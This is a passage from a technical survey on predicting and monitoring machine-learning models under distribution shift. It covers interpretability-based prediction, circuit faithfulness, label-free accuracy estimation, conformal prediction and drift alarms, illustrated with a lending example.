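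### Predicting which answers are right

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict which answers one model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, would get right on unfamiliar prompts. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model still uses a mechanism that researchers have already found on familiar prompts.

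One task asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. In slightly simplified form, the method works as follows:

1. Write down the procedure that the model appears to follow. Here, it compares the price with the limits, stores whether the price is in range and turns this result into "yes" or "no".
2. Find where the model stores the result. A search adjusts a small set of directions in the activations until copying the activity along them from one prompt to another has the expected effect. For example, copying "in range" into a prompt with too high a price should change the answer from "no" to "yes".
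3. Run the model on a new prompt, such as one with prices in lira instead of dollars, and save the activity along those directions.
4. Copy this activity into the model's runs on several familiar prompts that it answered correctly, and leave everything else in those runs unchanged.
5. Count how often the copied activity produces the answer it should.

With k familiar prompts, the score is

score = (number of runs that give the expected answer) / k

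If 15 of 16 runs give the expected answer, the score is 0.94, which suggests that the model processed the new prompt in the usual way. A low score suggests that the model did not store a clear result, so its answer is less likely to be right.

The calculation does not need the correct answer to the new prompt. The simplest version uses the model's own answer as the expected answer, so the method can miss errors in which the model stores a clear but wrong result.

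Huang and colleagues tested five tasks in ten shifted settings. Each test had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives AUCs for three of the tasks. Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The probe reads the activations at the end of the prompt.

| Task and prompts | Confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, familiar format | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
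| Prices, different currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Multiple choice, familiar format | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Multiple choice, with distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following instructions, familiar length | 0.68 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Following instructions, longer prompts | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

In the price task, the probe was best on familiar prompts but lost most of its predictive value when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten shifted settings. Its lead was small on multiple-choice questions, which range from law to algebra and probably share little beyond the format. Researchers know only part of the mechanism for answering these questions.

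All ten shifts changed features that should not affect the answer, such as wording, language or spelling. The correct procedure stayed the same, so it made sense to check whether the model still followed it. If a change in the world made the old procedure wrong, a model that still followed it would get a high score for a bad answer.

### Does an explanation have to be causal to predict?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses can reliably predict how it will behave when the data shift. Li and colleagues reply that prediction and causal explanation are separate goals, and that a feature can be useful for one but not the other.

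The evidence comes from ablations that forced every head to attend equally to all earlier positions. Networks with heads that always attended more to violations on the new strings became worse at following the nested rule after the ablation, as expected. Other networks had "sign-matching" heads, which attend to violations if the string's last position is a violation and to non-violations otherwise. These networks became better at following the nested rule, so the heads had been hindering its use even though their presence predicted it.

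The clash is weaker than this result suggests, because it appears only when the heads are classified by their behaviour on the new strings, which a forecaster would not have. When Li and colleagues classified the heads by their behaviour on the familiar strings, ablating either type tended to make networks follow the nested rule less often. About a quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to favouring violations on the new strings. In the question-forming models, ablating the heads that predicted the rule changed almost nothing, so they had no measurable role in it.

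The ablations lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average, but their effects on new strings were often large. The correlation between the effects on familiar and new strings was just 0.24. Li and colleagues suggest that backup components compensate for the ablated ones on familiar data but become unreliable elsewhere. An ablation that has no effect on past data is therefore weak evidence that a component will not matter later.

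Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*) independently tested the causal methods on two newer models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, and got mixed results. Each model wrote programs and then judged whether they were correct, and the researchers tried to predict which of these judgments were right. The table gives average AUCs for predictors fitted on one programming language and applied to another.

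| Predictor | Qwen3-Coder, same language | Qwen3-Coder, new language | gpt-oss, same language | gpt-oss, new language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Counterfactual simulation | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Probe on the causal directions only | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

On Qwen3-Coder, the probe on the causal directions beat the best non-causal method by a statistically significant 0.04 on average. On gpt-oss, neither causal method had a significant lead. Predictors did even worse when Campos and colleagues fitted them for Qwen3-Coder on algorithm puzzles and applied them to practical programming tasks that use software libraries, where every trained predictor scored slightly below chance.

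Where the causal methods helped, reading the activity along the causal directions worked as well as copying it into other runs, and it takes much less computation. The choice of directions mattered, since random sets of the same size predicted much worse. But a strong causal effect did not guarantee a useful predictor. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the activity changed the verdict as intended more than 90 per cent of the time, yet a probe on those directions did no better under shift than a probe on random ones. The activity controlled the model's verdict but barely predicted whether the verdict was right. Huang and colleagues had noticed something similar in the early layers of Llama.

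A causal role therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient for prediction. Li and colleagues could discover which patterns go with which rule because they had hundreds of networks, but a developer with one model can't do this. Causal methods work on a single model. They are also a better guide to changing a model's behaviour, since removing a feature that only accompanies the behaviour may do nothing or make things worse.

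Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. To test whether a claim is predictive, a developer could find a mechanism using one range of the data, then use it to predict the model's outputs on the rest.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders in new settings

A probe learns from examples, so it can fail under shift in the same ways as any other model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an early case in which Azaria and Mitchell trained probes to tell true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes could fail on statements containing a negation. The probes may have learned something that was only correlated with truth in their training data.

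*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that probes built from sparse autoencoder latents generally did worse on altered text than ordinary probes on raw activations. The researchers tested latents because a probe built from a few meaningful ones should have fewer accidental patterns to rely on. They trained probes on familiar text for eight tasks, using Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight language model from Google, and tested them on 300 altered examples for each task. Some alterations translated the text into another language, and others replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

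A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English text with an AUC of 0.99. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The label summarised the English examples well, but it would have misled anyone who took it to mean the concept of a living room and so expected the latent to work in French.

Kantamneni and colleagues also asked another model to remove latents that looked irrelevant to the task. On the living-room task and one other, this raised the AUC on shifted data by 0.02 and 0.05, far less than the shift had lowered it. Most of the drop apparently came from latents that looked relevant but did not generalize to the shifted data.

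Lee and colleagues describe a related case in which a feature for refusing requests, found using chat transcripts, did not generalise when the same model read ordinary web text. They also give a hypothetical example of a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is male and every man is a doctor. A neuron that responds to male doctors could represent either the profession or the gender, and no example from that data could distinguish the two. The training data underspecify both the model's behaviour and, in this example, the explanation of it.

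Latents can still reveal shortcuts. In one data set of human and AI-written text, Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that responded mainly to punctuation, yet distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.82 because the AI-written texts were more likely to end in a full stop. This is a good reason to distrust a detector trained on those texts, just as a newsgroup classifier's reliance on message headers was a good reason to distrust that classifier. But the autoencoder was not essential, because applying an ordinary probe to other text exposed the same shortcut.

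Some probes still work when the inputs change. *Legible Failures* (2026) used a probe to detect when language models make mistakes in matching up items from their prompts. The probe still outperformed the models' own confidence on all six models tested when the vocabulary, the distracting text or the amount of interfering material changed. Its average advantage was 0.10 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.14). Each shift changed only one of these and left the task the same, so the test was easier than a change from one kind of problem to another.

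### Circuits on other prompts

Researchers find a circuit by running a model on a set of prompts that represent a task. The circuit may therefore fail on new prompts even if the model saw plenty of similar text in training, so the data used to find the circuit matter as well as the data used to train the model.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, measured how well circuits carry over between versions of the same task. They scored each circuit by replacing the activity outside it:

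faithfulness = (circuit − baseline) / (full model − baseline)

Each term measures how strongly the model favours the correct answer over a particular wrong one. The baseline is the result when the circuit is ablated as well. A score of 1 means the circuit alone matches the full model.

In one task, the prompt lists the contents of several boxes and the model must recall what is in one of them. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found with questions about the first item scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

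Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task versions across four tasks and three models. They found a circuit for each version and counted it as transferring if it did about as well on the other version as that version's own circuit. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. Circuits for completing a repeated sequence transferred every time, so some mechanisms are more general than others.

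Using more varied prompts may not solve the problem. When Rai and colleagues mixed box questions with arithmetic, they found one circuit that scored 0.70 on the boxes and 0.92 on the arithmetic. But the circuit for either task alone failed on the other. The combined circuit was mostly a collection of connections from two separate mechanisms, which its high scores did not show. A developer who mistook it for one general mechanism would have little basis for predicting how the model handles a third kind of question.

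The faithfulness score can also rank the worse of two circuits higher. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared circuits of equal size found by four common methods on four language-model tasks. They called a circuit worse if it reproduced fewer of the full model's answers on held-out prompts. The score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, depending on the method.

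Geng and colleagues attribute this partly to the ablation. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the signals that the circuit receives, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the artificial signals. Other explanation methods have the same problem when they shuffle features or blank out words, but here the unfamiliar inputs arise inside the network. When the researchers restored selected original signals in 100 of the misranked pairs, the better circuit then scored higher in 96 of them.

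The size of these errors varies. In a separate test, Geng and colleagues altered known circuits by hand. When the replacement signals came from other prompts, the circuits that the score wrongly favoured matched the full model's answers less often than the better ones did, by an average of 1 to 4 percentage points in each task. When the replacements were zeros, the score chose the worse circuit in 53 per cent of pairs on a task about comparing years, and the average loss was 26 points. The measure of which circuit is better also relies on replaced signals, so it may share some of the distortion.

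After retraining a model, a developer may want to know whether an old circuit still exists. The answer can depend on small choices in the analysis, as Sheng and Fu (2026) show in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*. They compared versions of a transformer trained to predict steps in simple logical proofs. Two versions seemed to share many of their most important attention heads when a fixed rule broke ties between heads with equal scores, but the overlap fell sharply when ties were broken at random. A comparison based on groups of connections showed little overlap.

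### What a certified circuit guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) guarantees that the same parts of the network would still belong to a circuit if someone made a few changes to the examples used to find it. The guarantee does not cover new inputs, although the term "certified circuit" suggests that it does.

For a circuit that recognises crocodiles, the method starts with a set of crocodile photographs. It deletes each photograph with probability p, finds a circuit from those that remain and repeats this 1,000 times. Parts that the search selects in more than a share τ of the runs go into the circuit, after an allowance for sampling error. Parts that it selects only some of the time stay out. With 99.9 per cent confidence, the parts that were consistently in or out would keep that status after any r additions, removals or replacements of photographs, where

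r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The main image experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which gives r = 1. The certificate therefore covered a change to a single photograph, although larger sets of examples allow more changes.

This is useful protection against a circuit that depends on one odd example, but it does not establish that the circuit matches the network on new photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that classifiers find difficult, the certified circuits were right 94 per cent of the time and the full network only 7 per cent. The circuits therefore mispredicted the network's output on at least 87 per cent of those photographs, although Anani and colleagues present the circuits' accuracy as a success in generalisation.

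The 94 per cent is also easier to achieve than it sounds, because the researchers tested each circuit only on photographs of its own class. A crocodile circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would have scored 100 per cent. Removing the parts of the network that favour other answers makes this test easier. The gap was smaller for language. On shifted prompts for one task, the certified circuit in GPT-2 was right 91 per cent of the time, while the full model was right 79 per cent of the time.

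Anani and colleagues mention another kind of certificate, by Hadad, Katz and Bassan, that comes closer to a guarantee about new inputs. It uses a solver to prove that a fixed circuit stays faithful to the network when an input changes slightly. So far it has worked only on small models, and it covers only inputs close to known ones.

### Evidence from larger models

Much of the detailed evidence comes from very small networks. The bracket classifiers Li and colleagues trained had at most 153,000 parameters, and their question-forming models had about 19 million. They expect similar work on large models to be harder, because individual attention heads have less isolated roles in them and nobody knows in advance which rules the models might follow. Friedman and colleagues simplified one component at a time, so the errors from simplifying a whole circuit might be larger.

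Rai and colleagues looked for circuits in models with up to 8 billion parameters, and Campos and colleagues used two models, the larger with 30 billion. These open-weight models are well behind the strongest current systems, and usually only the developers of those systems can examine their internals.

One developer's study of a large commercial model, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), reports that activation probes, which detect particular properties of an input or a response, struggled when inputs changed to very long texts or to conversations with several turns. Both are ordinary uses of a chatbot, so a probe can fail on inputs that users would not consider unusual. Predicting what a model will do on new inputs from an understanding of its full mechanism is much harder than probing, and has so far succeeded only on narrow tasks in much smaller models.

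## Can accuracy be tracked when the right answers come late or never?

After deployment, a developer can record a model's inputs and outputs immediately, but can measure its errors only when labels arrive. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) separates monitoring before predictions reach users, when there are no labels, from monitoring afterwards, when labels sometimes become available. A lender that counts car-loan defaults over nine quarters has to monitor its model without labels for more than two years. During that time, it can watch for changes in the model's inputs, outputs or explanations, or try to estimate its accuracy.

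### Alarms on inputs and outputs

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is a common way to compare a feature's old and new values. At each value, it compares the share of old cases at or below that value with the share of new cases. The largest gap between the two shares is D. With n old and m new cases, the test raises an alarm at the 5 per cent level if, approximately,

D > 1.36 × √((n + m) / (n × m))

Suppose applicants' incomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $30,000, and the average rises by $300. The true gap is then 0.004. With a million old and a million new applications, the limit is 0.0019, so the test will almost certainly raise an alarm, although such a small rise would change very few lending decisions. With 500 applications in each group, the limit is 0.086, and average income would have to rise by about $6,500 for the true gap to reach it.

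The test can also miss a large change, because it checks one feature at a time. In the lender's past data, 4 per cent unemployment always came with rising house prices and 10 per cent with falling ones. Suppose that in the new data 4 per cent comes with falling prices and 10 per cent with rising ones, but each feature keeps the same values in the same proportions. D is then zero for both features, even though every combination is new.

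A test on outputs would detect this for some models. The both-needed model used to predict a default rate of 1 per cent in half the quarters and 5 per cent in the rest, and now predicts 1 per cent in all of them. The unemployment-only model's predictions keep their old distribution, so the test would detect nothing, even if the new combinations have changed how many people default. Training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones would reveal the new combinations whichever model was used, but would not show whether errors had increased.

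Many shifts are harmless. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) trained a network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on digits distorted in several ways. Only moving the digit within the image consistently and seriously hurt the network's performance, though to a person it looked like the mildest change. In *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) note that engineers use input drift as a proxy for lost performance even though the two are only weakly correlated.

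Repeating a test also produces false alarms. If nothing changes and a developer runs an independent test at the 5 per cent level every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46 per cent.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence (the probability it gives to its own answer) matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right in 80 per cent of the cases where its confidence is 80 per cent. A calibrated classifier's average confidence is therefore an estimate of its accuracy.

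Average thresholded confidence, the method that Garg and colleagues proposed, does not use the probabilities directly. It works in three steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy on old labelled cases that it did not train on.
2. Find a threshold such that the share of those cases with confidence above it equals the accuracy.
3. Estimate accuracy on new cases as the share with confidence above the same threshold.

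Here is an invented example with ten old loans and ten new ones.

| | Confidence in each prediction | Average | Above 0.70 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old loans | 0.95, 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.75, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.80 | 8 | 8 |
| New loans | 0.95, 0.90, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.55 | 0.75 | 6 | Unknown |

The model was right about eight of the old loans, and its confidence was above 0.70 for eight of them, so 0.70 can serve as the threshold. For the new loans, average confidence gives an estimated accuracy of 75 per cent and the threshold method gives 60 per cent. Ten loans are too few to choose between these estimates. Even with perfect calibration and independent outcomes, the actual accuracy on these ten loans would have a standard deviation of 13 percentage points around the average confidence. This is a problem for developers who monitor small batches,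 and Kivimäki (2025) warns that estimators that work well on whole datasets may do worse on such batches.

Suppose the government starts paying aid to people who lose their jobs. The model's five most confident predictions were all defaults, but with the aid all five borrowers repay. The model is right about three of the other five loans, including the one with confidence 0.75, so its accuracy is 30 per cent. The two estimates are still 75 and 60 per cent because the inputs and confidences have not changed. This is concept shift, and no estimate based on the same unlabelled inputs could have detected it.

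Confidence can rise as a model becomes less accurate. In a simple logistic model, confidence approaches 100 per cent as an input moves further from the boundary between the two answers. A jump in unemployment could make such a model almost certain that borrowers will default, at a time when aid is preventing defaults. Both methods would then show accuracy improving when it had fallen.

In experiments by Garg and colleagues, the threshold method estimated accuracy much better than average confidence did. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after calibration on old data.

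| New data | Average confidence | Threshold method |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs for a standard image test (ImageNet) | 6.0 | 2.2 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, same subgroups as in training | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| Objects, same subgroups as in training | 16.1 | 10.2 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 20.1 |

A new subgroup might be a breed of dog that is absent from the training data but should still be labeled "dog". Both methods did worst on new subgroups, the tests closest to inputs outside the support of the training data. The networks are several years old, so the exact errors may not apply to current models.

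No single method is best in later comparisons. In simulations with binary classifiers under covariate shift, Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, found that average confidence beat more complicated methods in many cases, but the ranking depended heavily on the case. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) applies the same averaging separately to each verdict of a safety classifier. This can show, for example, that the classifier's "safe" verdicts have become less reliable even though its overall accuracy has barely changed. The estimates are unbiased only while the confidence scores remain calibrated to current data, and scores calibrated on old labels may lose that calibration after a shift.

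### Reweighting old cases

Under covariate shift, a developer can also estimate the current error rate by reweighting old labelled cases, provided they cover the new inputs. This method, importance weighting, gives an input x the weight

w(x) = P_new(x) / P_old(x)

The estimated error rate is the average of w(x) × error over the old cases, where error is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one.

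Suppose nobody in the old data lived in a region with more than 12 per cent unemployment, but 10 per cent of new borrowers do. The weight for those regions would be 0.10 divided by zero, and there are no old cases to apply it to. If the estimated error rate for the other 90 per cent of borrowers is 10 per cent, the overall rate could range from 9 per cent, if the model is always right about the new regions, to 19 per cent, if it is always wrong. Reporting that range is more honest than reporting 10 per cent for everyone.

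Thin coverage is almost as bad. Suppose 10 of 10,000 old borrowers lived in such regions, and 20 per cent of new borrowers do. Each of the ten then has a weight of 200, and one more wrong prediction among them raises the estimated error rate by 2 percentage points. Software often caps the weights to keep the estimate stable. With a cap of 5, which Leest and colleagues use in their main experiments, the ten cases would determine less than 1 per cent of the estimate instead of 20. The estimate would look stable because the regions that had become more common had little effect on it.

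Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, weight the old data to recalibrate the model's confidence for the new mix of inputs, then average the recalibrated values to estimate performance. Their method gave the best estimates in a comparison across more than 900 combinations of dataset and model. It isn't guaranteed to work under concept shift or outside the support of the old data, so it would not have solved the lender's problem in 2020.

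### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers, or an interval for a number, and guarantees how often it contains the correct one. This share is its coverage. The standard version sets aside labelled calibration cases that the model did not train on, and gives each a score:

score = 1 − the probability the model gave to the correct answer

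Suppose a lender has 99 calibration loans and wants coverage of 90 per cent. It sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as its threshold, say 0.7. For a new loan, the set contains every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the model gives repayment a probability of 0.9 and default 0.1, the set contains only "repay". If the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, the set contains both answers, so the lender cannot rule out either one at this level of coverage.

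If the new loan comes from the same distribution as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (ignoring ties). It therefore has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90, even if the model is poor. This guarantee is an average over all loans, so coverage could be 95 per cent for most borrowers and 50 per cent for a small group.

When the data drift, the coverage guarantee no longer has a basis. Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, tested conformal sets for a model that classifies networks of connected points. When they made the background connections denser but left the patterns that determine the answer unchanged, coverage broke down in all 30 runs. They also found that coverage can be fragile when the model is very confident. Its calibration scores bunch near zero, so the threshold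 is near zero too, and a harmless change can then push many correct answers out of the sets. In their tests, this left coverage as much as 53 percentage points below its target.

The weighted version, which Szandala and Raczkowski trace to Tibshirani and colleagues, corrects for covariate shift by giving each calibration score the weight w(x). It also includes the new case's own weight in the total, with an infinite score because its correct answer is unknown. If the 99 calibration weights add up to 99, any new loan with a weight above 11 accounts for more than a tenth of the total. The threshold for 90 per cent coverage is then infinite, and the set contains every possible answer, which makes it useless for a decision but does not give a false impression of certainty. The same happens for any input outside the old support.

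Gibbs and Candès proposed an adaptive version that needs no assumption about how the data shift, but does need labels. After each case, it adjusts the miss rate it aims for:

next rate = current rate + γ × (target rate − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the last set left out the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and γ controls the size of the adjustment. With a target of 0.10 and γ of 0.05, a miss lowers the rate from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next sets are wider. Each success raises the rate by 0.005, so nine successes undo one miss. With these settings, the average miss rate over the first 1,000 cases must be within 1.9 percentage points of the target for any sequence of data. Over the first 100 cases, the margin is 19 points, so the guarantee allows an average miss rate as high as 29%.

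| Version | What it assumes or needs | What it guarantees at a 90 per cent target | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | New cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases | At least 90 per cent coverage on average | Until the distribution changes |
| Weighted | Covariate shift and correct weights | At least 90 per cent coverage on average | While the relation between inputs and answers holds and the weights are current |
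| Adaptive | The label of each case before the next prediction | Average coverage approaches 90 per cent under any shift | Over a long run of cases, not in any particular month |

The adaptive version could miss every answer during a bad quarter and offset those misses with very wide sets later. Late labels make this worse. With car loans, the adjustment would respond to misses more than two years old.

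### Alarms for a real rise in error

When labels do arrive, a developer has to decide whether a run of errors is bad luck or a real decline. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that a developer can check after every new label without accumulating false alarms. It compares two bounds:

alarm if L > U + ε

U is an upper bound on the model's error rate on old data, L is a lower bound on its average error rate since deployment, and ε is the increase the developer will tolerate. The test raises an alarm when L exceeds U + ε. Suppose the old error rate is about 10 per cent, with an upper bound of 12.5 per cent, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The alarm is then raised when L exceeds 17.5 per cent.

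The lower bound already accounts for repeated checking. If the true average never rises by more than the tolerance, the chance that the test ever raises an alarm is at most δ, which the developer chooses. This holds for any kind of shift, provided the cases are independent and the loss for each case is bounded. The test can also track other measures, such as the coverage of prediction sets. Podkopaev and Ramdas used it this way on photographs with added fog, and only the thickest fog consistently lowered coverage by more than the 5 points they allowed.

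The guarantee limits false alarms but does not ensure a quick response. Because the test uses the average since deployment, a long good record can hide a recent decline. If a model has an error rate of 10 per cent for three years and then 30 per cent, with the same number of cases each month, its average takes a year to reach 15 per cent. Even someone who knew the true error rates would wait that long for the average to rise by more than 5 points. One remedy is to start a new test at every step and act on the first alarm from any of them. This weakens the guarantee, because false alarms will eventually happen, but the average wait for one is at least 1/δ steps.

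Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues adapt the test to work without new labels in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024). They train a second model to predict the first model's error from the input. On old labelled data, they choose a cut-off for the predicted error that separates cases with large errors from the rest reasonably well. After deployment, they count the new cases above the cut-off and raise an alarm if there are too many.

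In thousands of artificial shifts on four datasets, this test caught 83 per cent of the shifts that it would have caught with true errors, and 11 per cent of its alarms were false. It worked even though the second model typically explained less than 30 per cent of the variation in errors. Results were weaker on real shifts. These were tested with models that predicted people's income from US census data, trained on data from one state in 2014 and used in other states and later years. The test caught 48 per cent of harmful shifts, and about 2 per cent of its alarms were false. A simpler test that averaged the predicted errors caught 1 per cent of harmful shifts.

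The limit on false alarms now depends on the assumption that the share of cases wrongly marked as large errors does not rise after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations in their experiments. Missed alarms are a bigger worry under concept shift. The second model uses only the inputs, so if aid changes who defaults but not the inputs, the number of cases it marks as large errors will not change.

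Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a few true labels to correct many artificial ones. Another model, or the deployed model itself, supplies the artificial labels. In its basic form, the estimate is

error = artificial error on unlabelled cases + (true error − artificial error) on labelled cases

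Suppose the artificial labels imply an error rate of 12 per cent on thousands of unlabelled cases. On a small labelled sample, they imply 11 per cent, but the true labels give 16 per cent. The corrected estimate is 12 + (16 − 11) = 17 per cent. Bad artificial labels make the estimate less precise but do not bias it, so the limit on false alarms holds whatever their quality.

Each time step in the experiments supplied one labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones.

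| Task | Step at which average error passed the limit | Alarm with true and artificial labels | Alarm with true labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying increasingly noisy images | 600 | About 760 | About 800 |
| Answering increasingly difficult questions | 280 | About 500 | About 530 |

The artificial labels shortened the delay by 20 per cent in the first task and 12 per cent in the second. A test with no true labels never raised an alarm in the image task. Better artificial labels led to earlier alarms. On the question task, the average alarm came at step 450 with GPT-4.1 as the labeller and at step 509 with the smallest labeller tested. But even the fastest alarm in the image task came 160 steps late, although Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25 per cent chance of a false alarm, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delay.

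The few true labels must come from a random sample of current cases. A hospital could ask doctors to check a random sample of scans each week. A lender cannot do the same, because nobody knows yet which of this month's loans will default. The first labels to arrive are also unrepresentative, since a borrower can default on a five-year loan after three months, but repaying it on schedule takes the full five years.

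### Reproducing a shift on old data

A shift in the recorded inputs can come from a change in the population or from a fault in the software that prepares the data. Leest and colleagues give the example of a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If subscribers listen less, more of them are likely to leave. If the software fails to match listening records to accounts and fills the gaps with zeros, the data also show less listening, but subscribers are no more likely to leave than before.

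Importance weighting treats the second case like the first. It gives more weight to past subscribers who really had stopped listening, although many of the new zeros belong to active listeners. Leest and colleagues instead reproduce both kinds of change on old data, where they know the labels:

1. Use the records that the data software keeps, such as which matches failed, to identify the faults.
2. Introduce the same faults into the old data.
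3. Reweight the old cases to match the current population, using only features that the faults did not affect.
4. Run the model on the altered data and compare its predictions with the old labels.

The developer can estimate how much accuracy they would gain by repairing a fault by running the test again with that fault removed. The table shows the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, when some data were missing.

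| Task | Assume no change | Importance weighting | Reproduce faults only | Reproduce both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve benchmark tasks | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Subscribers leaving | 13.5 | 4.9 | 12.3 | 3.0 |
| Loan defaults | 6.7 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.5 |

Reproducing both changes was usually best, but assuming no change gave a smaller error for the F1 score on loan defaults (2.9 points compared with 3.4). The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers introduced the faults themselves and the main experiments assumed that the developer had identified them all.

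In a simulated twelve-week deployment of the subscriber model, labels took 37 days to arrive. The method helped to rank repairs. In week 6, the failure to match user profiles affected many subscribers, but fixing it would have helped little, and correcting a payment code would have helped most. In week 8, the method missed a sharp fall in performance. The share of subscribers leaving had nearly doubled in a week, for reasons that Leest and colleagues could not establish. The method reproduces changes that developers can observe in the inputs and software, and assumes that the relation between inputs and labels otherwise stays the same. It therefore cannot use old labels to detect that people have started leaving for a reason that is not in the data.

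### What to do after an alarm

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause, which the alarm does not show. A software fault needs repair, while a changed population may require recalibration or retraining. While developers investigate, they can warn the people who use the predictions and switch to a fallback.

One response is to let the model abstain on difficult cases. According to *Suitability Filter* (2025), the first such methods for neural networks rejected predictions with low confidence. If the model in the ten-loan example decides only the six new loans with confidence above 0.70, its expected accuracy rises from 75 to 86 per cent, provided it is still calibrated. After the aid begins, the same rule leaves the model with five wrong decisions out of six, an accuracy of 17 per cent, compared with 30 per cent on all ten loans. Abstaining on inputs far from the training data may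 be safer after a shift like that of 2020, but it would not catch a change in how familiar inputs relate to outcomes.

The lender can refer the rejected cases to a person. A loan officer may know about a new aid programme that the model has no input for, as banks did when they adjusted their loss forecasts in 2020. The reviewer's answer can also serve as a new label in a task such as reading a scan, but not in lending, where the loan officer's decision is another prediction and only the borrower's later payments will show whether it was right.

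A fallback helps only if it does not have the same fault as the model it replaces. Replacing a complex loss model with a simple equation would have achieved little in 2020 if neither included government aid. A temporary limit on new lending depends less on the forecast, but it turns away some people who would have repaid. Restoring an old data process does not always help either. In week 12 of the subscriber example, replacing out-of-date listening records with fresh ones would have lowered the model's F1 score, because the model would have missed more subscribers who were about to leave.

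Retraining can correct for a changed relation, but it requires enough labels from the new conditions and works only as long as those conditions last. The developer also has to recompute the confidence threshold, the conformal calibration scores and the baseline error rate, because all three describe the old model.

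## Do changes in explanations warn that a model is in trouble?

Some researchers monitor a model's explanations rather than its inputs or outputs, because input alarms often go off for changes that do not affect predictions and output alarms can miss changes that cancel out. A developer can calculate attributions for each new case without waiting for its label, and a change in them may show that predictions now depend on different features.

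### Turning explanations into an alarm

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Shift*, define explanation shift as a difference between the distribution of a model's explanations on reference data and on new data. Their detector works in five steps:

1. Set aside reference cases that the model did not train on, and calculate the attributions for each.
2. Calculate attributions for the new cases with the same model.
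3. Train a classifier on half of all these cases to tell old from new, using only the attributions.
4. Measure the classifier's AUC on the other half. The further it is above 0.5, the larger the shift.
5. Explain the classifier. If it is a logistic regression, its coefficients show which attributions have changed.

If the model and the explanation settings are fixed, an attribution depends only on the input, so the distribution of attributions can't change unless the distribution of inputs does. Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction, so any change in the distribution of predictions also changes the distribution of Shapley values. A perfect test on Shapley values would therefore detect every change that a perfect test on predictions detects, but none that a perfect test on inputs misses. Real tests are imperfect, so attributions can still make some changes easier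 to detect.

### Which changes raise the alarm

In one of the paper's examples, a model adds two independent features, x₁ + x₂, and the features then swap ranges. Each attribution is the feature's value minus its average before the swap.

| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |
| x₂ | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 |
| Attribution of x₁ | −0.5 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
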